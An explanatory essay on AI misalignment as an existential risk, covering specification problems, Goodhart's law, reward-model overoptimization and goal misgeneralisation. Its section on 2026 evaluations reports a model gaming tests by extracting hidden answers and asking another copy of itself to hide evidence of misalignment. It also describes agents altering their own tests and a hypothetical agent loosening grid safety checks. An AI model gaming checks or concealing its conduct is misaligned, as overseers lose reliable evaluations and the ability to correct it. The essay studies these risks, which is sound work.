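# The alignment problem as a source of existential risk from AI, and the role of a definition of intelligence

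## What is the alignment problem, and when is a risk existential?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, a huge stock of unsaleable bottles has bankrupted him. The factory worked as programmed, but the owner wanted a profitable business, and maximum productivity was similar enough to that goal that he missed the difference.

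The alignment problem is the challenge of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend. One man loses his business when this fails in the bottle factory, but many researchers fear that the same kind of failure in a system far more capable than people could end in human extinction, or leave people alive with no say over their future. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, places the alignment problem at the core of many worries about catastrophe from AI. The strength of the argument that misalignment poses such a risk depends partly on how it defines "intelligence".

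### Whose intentions, and which values?

Researchers often use the term "intent alignment" for a narrow reading of the problem, in which a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns motive, so a human assistant who books the wrong train because she misremembers her employer's plans still counts as aligned, and better information will correct her mistake. If she books it because a rival is paying her, she is not aligned, and better information only makes her more dangerous. The definition does not require the operator's goals to be good.

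Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to encode values or principles in an AI system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values or principles to encode. He then considers six things a system might follow and finds problems with the first five. A system that follows instructions literally can do what people asked but not what they wanted, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Following the intention behind the instruction is better, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. A system could infer preferences from behaviour, but many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and people who have lived with deprivation learn to want less. Asking what a person would want if she were rational and well informed removes some errors,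 though she might still want to hurt someone. Her objective interests are a firmer guide, but it may be in her interest to steal, which she is not entitled to do.

The last option is to align the system with values, so that it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel prefers this option, in the form of principles that combine elements of the others, but he accepts that it raises the awkward question of who chooses the principles. He proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, instead of searching for the one true morality to build in.

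Gabriel doubts that the two parts of the problem can be fully separated, with engineers learning to load values now and society picking the values later. A method that trains a system to maximise a total score over time fits utilitarian ethics, which also maximises a total, more easily than it fits an ethics of rights that nobody may override. The way people build the system may therefore limit the values they can give it.

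Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim, which is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, which is to align it with the best scheme for a whole society or the world. A system that wiped out humanity would fail even the minimalist aim, so we can discuss extinction without first settling which scheme is best. Such a system could still be intent-aligned if it caused the disaster by mistake while trying to do what its operator wanted, for instance by building a more capable successor that did not share its aims. It could also be intent-aligned if its operator wanted everyone dead, but that would be misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI, from misalignment, where the system itself pursues something other than what people intended. An AI that obediently helps a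 terrorist build a weapon is therefore a case of misuse, not of misalignment in the narrow sense. The paper adds systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or concentrated power, which can arise without any single system behaving badly.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry dates from the first years of electronic computing. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should therefore expect to lose control to them eventually. In another remark that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that the species would still feel "greatly humbled". He did not discuss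 the machines' goals in either remark.

Wiener discussed machines that learned to play checkers from the record of their own games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that someone who lets a machine improve its own strategy no longer understands many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions. People also control a process by watching and correcting it, which they cannot do if the machine acts faster than they can follow. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and is close to drowning when his master comes home. Wiener wrote that with a machine of that kind we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...".

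Wiener applied the point to war. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival, if the games' rules of victory did not match what the country really wanted. He also thought that intelligence made the difficulty worse. A slaveholder wants a slave who is clever enough to help but also obedient, and Wiener held that these two wishes conflict. He thought that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less clever Roman master.

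In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. He wrote that this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, he called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is what researchers now call alignment. Good still wanted the machine built, and his 1965 paper opens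 with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

### When is a catastrophe existential?

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the term "existential risk" in this context. In 2002 he defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2012 version specifies that this potential is for desirable future development. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. In plain words, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

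The second half of the definition matters for AI because people could survive and still lose everything it refers to. Besides extinction, Grey and Segerie list the permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced systems and a totalitarian regime that becomes impossible to remove. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of about a tenth of the world's population, from which recovery remains possible. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people. Both were catastrophes in this sense, and humanity recovered from them. People usually make a technology safer by studying its accidents, but nobody would be in a position to do that after an existential catastrophe.

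*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it puts planet-wide violence that humanity outlives in a lesser class. This has some force as a complaint about where people direct their concern, since a war that killed a billion people would be just as terrible if the survivors could rebuild. But the chapter overstates the bar when it treats extinction as the test, because Bostrom's definition also covers outcomes in which humanity survives with its prospects permanently cut down. Someone who shows that a misaligned AI system could cripple the banks or the power supply has shown that it could cause a catastrophe. To show that the risk is existential, they must also show that people could not take back control afterwards.

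### How do current models get their behaviour?

The present debate centres on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers produce a model's behaviour by training it in stages, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line.

In pre-training, developers gather a large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and train the model to predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction. The resulting model can continue text of any kind. When given a question, it may answer,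 or it may produce more questions, because its training data also contains lists of questions.

To turn this into a useful assistant, developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The second model can then score the language model's new answers without a person reading each of them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

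For some tasks, a computer program can score the model's work. It can compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on a piece of software. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the successful ones. Developers use this method to teach models long chains of reasoning and tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program.

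Training on human ratings and training on checked tasks are both forms of reinforcement learning. As Bales and colleagues explain, the designer does not specify how the system should do the task. The system tries, receives a score, and changes in ways meant to improve that score. So developers choose the texts, the raters and the tests, but they do not write a purpose into the model, and they cannot simply find one by inspecting the resulting parameters.

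### Agents, goals and rewards

An agent, in this debate, is a system that perceives its environment and chooses actions to achieve a goal. A chatbot that answers one question barely fits this definition, if at all, but a model that opens files and runs programs until it has finished a task fits it much better. Bales and colleagues stress that the argument does not assume that AI systems will be conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires. For a system to have a goal, it is enough that its behaviour steers towards some outcome and that it finds another route when something blocks the way.

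A final goal is a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one the system pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. If a machine has the final goal of making bottles, buying sand is an instrumental goal, and the machine will drop it as soon as someone offers cheaper glass.

Reward is the numerical score that training uses to reinforce some behaviour over other behaviour. Developers can seldom measure what they want, so they base the reward on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Gabriel retells a case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, as do Bales and colleagues. Researchers wanted an agent that would win races, and as a proxy they rewarded it for the points the game awards along the way. The trained agent steered the boat in circles, repeatedly collecting points, and never finished the race. Similarly, a rater's approval is a proxy for a good answer,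 and a passed test is a proxy for software that works.

Bales and colleagues distinguish the reward used to train a system from the system's final goal. Developers may use a reward signal in training, but on their account it remains an open question whether the finished system has goals of its own. Similarly, a dog that learned to sit for biscuits may now want biscuits, want to please its owner, or just have a habit of sitting, and its behaviour in the kitchen looks the same in each case. Reward and final goal are easy to confuse, and textbooks encourage the confusion. One that Gabriel quotes describes maximising total reward as the agent's "sole objective".

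### The standard argument

With these terms in place, the argument from misalignment to existential risk runs as follows.

1. People can build very capable AI systems, which would exceed human performance across most of the tasks that matter, and they may well do so.
2. The final goals of such a system may differ from what its developers, its users or humanity intend.
3. Most such goals would give the system reason to gain power and resources and to resist correction, because a system that keeps running and controls more can do more for almost any goal (instrumental convergence).
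4. If a system that capable acted on those reasons, humans could not recover control.

If all four hold, a failure to solve the alignment problem could cost humanity its future for good, which makes it an existential risk.

Authors divide the argument differently. Häggström uses a shorter version by the philosophers Müller and Cannon. One of its premises is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and another is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bales and colleagues organise the argument around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. The list above has no separate step for the question about deployment. Bales and colleagues answer it by saying that some people will not take the danger seriously, that companies and governments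 will compete, and that a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous once in use. They advise readers to treat the whole argument as aiming for plausibility, not proof.

The argument depends on the meaning of "intelligence" at several of these points. The claim that very capable AI is feasible is usually about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The claim that its goals may differ from ours relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence in that thesis means skill at finding means to an end. Step 3 requires the same skill, since the system has to work out that power would help it. Müller and Cannon believe that the argument depends on this change of meaning, while Häggström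 believes that skill at finding means is enough for the whole argument.

The claim that humans could not recover control may need the word "intelligence" least. According to Bales and colleagues, this claim depends on the systems being very good at the particular tasks that bring power, and they suggest "supercapability" as a better name for this. They also describe two ways AI could gain power without any single system outclassing humanity. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable systems could prevail by numbers if they cooperated. People might also hand over power themselves, for example if an army gave AI systems control of its drones.

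## Why is it hard to specify what we want from a capable system?

The second step of the standard argument is that a very capable system may have final goals that differ from what people intended. This can happen when people give the system the wrong objective because they cannot fit everything they care about into it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that alignment is very difficult, illustrated the problem with a story about a genie. Barnett (2023) retells it in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he wishes for her to be farther from its centre. The genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building, but the man also wanted her to live. He could add that she must survive and not be badly burned, but the wish would still not protect her eyesight,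 her memory or anyone standing on the pavement below.

A human rescuer would fill these gaps without noticing them, because she shares most of the man's preferences and knows the rest from living among people. A program that searches for the highest-scoring option will sacrifice anything the score leaves out whenever doing so raises the score, even slightly.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Exam results are a fair guide to a school's teaching until the school's funding depends on them and teachers start to drill pupils for the exam. In AI the measure is the proxy, which usually tracks the real aim in situations people have already seen. But a strong optimiser searches for the situations with the highest score, many of which nobody has seen.

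A small example shows why the strength of the optimiser matters. Suppose a town has 10 million pounds to divide between roads and clinics. It spends x million on roads and y million on clinics, so x + y = 10. Each extra million spent on either does less good than the one before, and the true value of the budget to the residents is √x + √y. The officials ask a planning program to improve the town, but the score they give it depends only on x.

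| Roads, x (the proxy) | Clinics, y | True value, √x + √y | True value if it is ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

The town starts with 2 million for roads. A weak program that reaches x = 5 makes the residents better off, because the roads were short of money. Beyond that point, each further million for roads hurts residents more through lost clinic funding than it helps them, and beyond x = 8 they are worse off than at the start. A program strong enough to reach x = 10 closes every clinic. The score rises the whole way, so officials who watch only the score see steady improvement. A trial with the weak program would have given them good evidence that the score tracks residents' welfare.

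The last column replaces the square roots with natural logarithms. The best division is still 5 and 5, but the value now falls without limit as spending on clinics approaches zero. With square roots, the worst possible result was 3.16, which is bad but bearable. With logarithms, no amount of road makes up for losing the clinics. The harm from an omission therefore depends on what the objective omits and how far the optimiser can reduce it.

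### When is the harm unlimited?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only J < L of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that proxy as far as the limits allow.

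Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could trade away a little more of that attribute for more of something the proxy includes. This may be harmless, because people may be able to live with the minimum.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is not harmless. Take any level of utility for the person, however low. The theorem guarantees that optimising the proxy eventually brings the person down to that level or below it, provided that two conditions hold:

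1. The set of possible states at least as good as any given level is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

The first condition holds, for example, when the values of the attributes add together, their costs add together, and each attribute brings less benefit relative to its cost as it increases. The condition is also necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that the robot can raise indefinitely while the person's situation keeps returning to a tolerable level. The result does not depend on the robot's optimisation method.

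The town with square roots fails the second condition. Spending on clinics cannot go below zero, and at zero the residents still have a value of 3.16. So the theorem shows that an incomplete objective leads to disaster if it omits something vital and the optimiser can use that thing up, but not that every incomplete objective does. Whether a real system could do this depends on how powerful it is.

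Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends articles and videos. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer scores the system on revenue and engagement. Overall value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it began. The same happens if the designer chooses any other two of the four attributes.

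Either of two changes to the model would remove the problem. The first is to have the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot would then have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is to let the person regularly replace the proxy with one that names the attributes that currently matter most. In the town, the officials would switch the score to clinics once the roads had caught up. This works if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also works only while the robot lets people change its objective, and the third step of the standard argument gives reasons why a capable system might not.

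### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

A designer might respond by writing a longer objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how long it would have to be. The paper considers objectives that score outcomes, such as "cancer is cured", rather than objectives that score the system's actions directly, such as imitating a human doctor. People want to score outcomes because it lets them ask for things they do not know how to do.

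One argument rests on a comparison between two kinds of failure. A humanoid robot with random settings falls over, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that skilfully maximises a random objective rearranges the world into whatever scores highest, and almost none of those arrangements suit people. On this view, the danger comes from competence, so a system that does nothing is safer than one that skilfully pursues the wrong objective. Performance counts as catastrophic in this argument when it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases.

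Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information about people's true preferences that a safe objective has to contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might find itself in. The highest of these chances is p. The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify a long list of safe fallbacks. If each outcome has one chance in a million of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

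The theorem makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about the next. Human preferences are related, and someone who learns that people hate losing their electricity in January can guess how they feel about losing it in February. Marklund and colleagues offer a second theorem in which outcomes fall into clusters, with the same value within each cluster and independent values between them, and they argue that the requirement can stay just as large. But people infer the value of one kind of outcome from another all the time, and language models do it fairly well too. So the theorem is a good reason not to expect an exhaustive list of safe outcomes, but a weaker reason to think that a system could not learn what people value from a manageable amount of evidence.

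They also find that a modest amount of information can be useful if the agent is limited. Under a mild condition, some combination of objective and level of optimisation will do better than no information at all, just as the weak planning program helped the town.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that safety may not require a full account of good outcomes. Most importantly, according to the paper, a system must reject options for going rogue whenever it has them, much as an honest accountant does not steal even if she disagrees with her employer about politics. This disposition applies to actions, so the theorem of Marklund and colleagues does not cover it. It is also a much smaller target than the whole of human value. Developers would still have to make the disposition hold in every dangerous situation the system meets, including ones unlike anything in its training.

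### From the boat race to language models

The boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race is the best-known early case of reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The case showed that a system's score can diverge from its designers' aim, but it did not measure how that gap grows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to compare a proxy for human judgement with actual human judgement, but collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as the preferred answer. They used these labels to train smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.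 They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In "best-of-n" sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores adjust the language model itself. To measure how hard they had optimised, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R under best-of-n sampling follows

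R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises from zero, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back at zero by d = α/β, where all the benefit has gone. This has the same shape as the town's budget. They settled on the formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula, R = d(α − β log d).

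Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same d, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This counts against the claim that a more capable system always exploits a flawed score more severely. In these experiments, the amount of optimisation caused the damage. But the two language models had only 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and they could only write answers, with no way to tamper with the scoring.

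Developers have since tried methods that skip the proxy model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula from reinforcement learning fits them. It measured quality by how often the model GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a human-written one. Models pick up on simple features of the preferred answers, such as a tendency to be longer. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

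More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on newer models, with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 41 per cent. Doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. They conclude that developers should let K grow only in step with log M, because increasing it faster risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

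### Cheating in 2026

Current models take actions as well as writing answers, which gives them more ways to score well without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, encountered this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR tries to measure a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

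METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

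The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

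METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The testers wanted to know how well the model could do the work, and they used passing the tests as a proxy. The model found enough other ways to pass that passing no longer measured its ability. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

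There is less evidence from other sources, but it supports the same conclusion. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model cheating on tasks in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. Smith describes similar behavior in METR's preliminary results for the earlier GPT-5.4, which had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours when attempts to manipulate the scoring counted as failures, but this news item is AI-generated and deserves less trust. Marklund and colleagues cite 2026 reports of coding agents that altered the tests meant to check their work. They imagine the same behavior in an agent that runs a power grid and is scored on avoiding outages and passing safety simulations. The agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edit the simulator so that it still passes, leaving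 the grid vulnerable to a catastrophic blackout.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating hurt nobody, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might only have learned to hide it. In one of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI approved the text before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. Researchers have also found that reward hacking in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, which the next section covers.

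### Won't an intelligent system know what we meant?

Many people object that the genie in Yudkowsky's story is stupid. They argue that anything clever enough to be dangerous would know that the man wanted his mother alive, so it would not make the mistake.

A capable system would probably know what its designers intended, but it could still pursue a different objective. In a passage that Barnett quotes, MIRI's research agenda compares a misaligned system with people who learn about evolution. People can understand perfectly well that natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex leads to children, and still use contraception. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating looks like a modest example of the same problem in an AI system. Some of its strategies broke the rules of the task, and its attempts to conceal evidence suggest that it had some idea people would disapprove.

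Researchers disagree about how much of the old argument survives now that language models understand people so well. Barnett argues that these models have weakened it. He distinguishes three things a system might do: understand human values, provide a specification of them that people can use, and care about them. By a specification he means a function that people can use to judge how good or bad any outcome is. Understanding human values is not enough to provide one, because a system could lie or stay silent when asked.

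According to Barnett, MIRI's writers expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them. He cites a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and a 2017 talk in which Soares, like Wiener before him, used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom, calling it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Yet GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and will give its judgment when asked. Barnett concludes that people could soon use such a model's answers as an adequate value function, so specifying values is easier than MIRI thought. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later he wrote that language models usually do what users mean, and that the old fear of a machine that follows a flawed goal too literally does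 not describe them.

MIRI's researchers reply that Barnett has misread the argument. Yudkowsky says he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argues that the complexity of human values matters because the system has to have those values as its own preferences, which is much harder to achieve than getting it to predict them. He compares progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful parts but do not fix the reason the machine will not run.

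Soares adds that the hard part of specification was always finding a goal that stays good when a very powerful system optimises for it, rather than answering everyday moral questions. He thinks humans cannot simply state such a goal, although careful people might arrive at it indirectly, for example by setting up a process of reflection. If the system relied on a language model's picture of human judgement instead, small errors in that picture could grow into large differences in the result. Others object that a model trained on people's approval has learned what people approve of, so its answers are another proxy for what people want. Barnett's defenders say that a good model of human values inside the system is still progress, because designers can then try to make that model the system's target instead of building a target from scratch.

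Barnett is right that the literal-minded genie is a poor picture of today's language models, and the passages he quotes treat specification as a serious problem in its own right. But he concludes that a model's answers could serve as an adequate value function, and that requires more than ordinary good judgement. The proxies of Gao and colleagues also scored ordinary answers reasonably well, but they failed when a search went through enough answers to find the ones they scored wrongly. A value function with a human level of judgement could fail in the same way if a superintelligent system searched for its errors. The part of the old argument about machines that misunderstand plain instructions therefore no longer holds. The problem of strong optimisation remains, as does the separate question of whether a system comes to care about what it understands. Some philosophers believe that real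 intelligence would include reflecting on one's goals and would close this gap between understanding and caring, a view that a later section examines.

### Learning the goal from people

If people cannot write the objective down, they can try to have the system learn it from them. The main example is training language models on human ratings. This helps because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have described in advance. For example, a rater can pick the more tactful of two letters without defining tact.

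The ratings also contain errors. Random ones, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, do limited damage. Aouad and colleagues added random noise to their comparisons and found that the gain still grew according to the same law. Systematic errors are worse, because more data makes a model learn them more accurately. If raters cannot check a long calculation, they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and a model that trains on their choices will learn to sound confident. Better raters would not remove the whole problem, however. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model was by definition never wrong, but over-optimisation still appeared because the proxy had learned from a limited number of examples.

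Another approach changes the system's objective. In an assistance game, an idea that researchers associate with Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the system tries to satisfy a person's preferences but does not know what they are. It has to learn them from what the person says and does, and while it is uncertain, it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

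Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw away a pile of papers. Throwing them away has a value of 10 if the owner wants them gone and −20 if she does not, and asking her first subtracts 0.5 for the bother. If the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that she wants them gone, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it asks, it throws the papers away only when she says yes, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5, so it asks. A robot told only to keep the house tidy would have thrown the papers away without asking.

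Once the robot is 99 per cent sure, acting is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and asking is worth only 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4, so it stops asking. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, but if the robot has misunderstood how her behaviour reveals her wishes, it may be very sure and wrong, with no reason left to listen to her. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that sincerely tries to optimise human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Uncertainty keeps a system open to correction only while it lasts, and only if the truth is among the possibilities the system considers.

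Developers can also write principles in ordinary language, in a document often called a constitution, and have a language model judge answers by them. This uses the understanding that Barnett describes and needs fewer human ratings. Outsiders can also read the principles and argue with them, which they cannot do with a million individual ratings. But a principle such as "be helpful and avoid harm" doesn't settle what to do when helping one person harms another, so the judging model has to decide what it means in each case. Those decisions then become the score that training optimises. Marklund and colleagues' argument covers objectives from both constitutions and human ratings, as long as the result is a fixed score for outcomes and a sufficiently capable system maximises it. They think a system that keeps learning people's preferences while it works is more promising, which matches what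 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found when they let the person update the proxy.

All of these methods leave open whose preferences the system should learn. Developers face Gabriel's normative question about which values to encode when they decide whom to hire as raters, whose behaviour to observe, or who writes the constitution. Disagreement also causes a technical problem when developers combine raters' judgements into one score. Suppose 60 of 100 raters want a medical assistant to give a bad prognosis bluntly, and 40 want it to be gentle. A model that learns a single score from their choices will rate the blunt answer higher, and strong optimisation will then make the assistant blunt with almost every patient, including those who would prefer it to be gentle. Hiring more raters from the same population would only make the estimate of the 60 per cent more precise.

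## Do trained systems end up with the goals they were trained for?

Even if a reward gave the right score to everything a system did in training, the system could end up with the wrong goal. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, they earn the same score, so the reward cannot select between them.

A delivery robot might be rewarded for reaching pharmacies in a town where every pharmacy has a green sign and nothing else does. The goals "go to the pharmacy" and "go to the green sign" would produce the same routes there. Its owners would find out which goal the robot had learned only when they moved it to a town where the garden centre also has a green sign.

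Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, because the robot at the garden centre earns no reward.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is several years old and used small neural networks that played video games, so it illustrates the idea but gives little evidence of how often current models go wrong in this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else is worth any. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of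 moves.

In training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right end of the level.

Later work measured how little the coin mattered. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies in the path of anything heading that way. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison using an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have,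 so it may not have been wholly indifferent to the coin.

The same pattern appeared in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training rewards fit the goal of reaching yellow things as well as they fit the goal of reaching lines.

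A third game shows how an agent can come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. The agent earned points for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward.

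Like Bales and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues judge whether a system has a goal by its behaviour. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in a new setting. One explanation treats it as an agent that pursues some reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and yet the goal-seeking explanation fits better, that is, if

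p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

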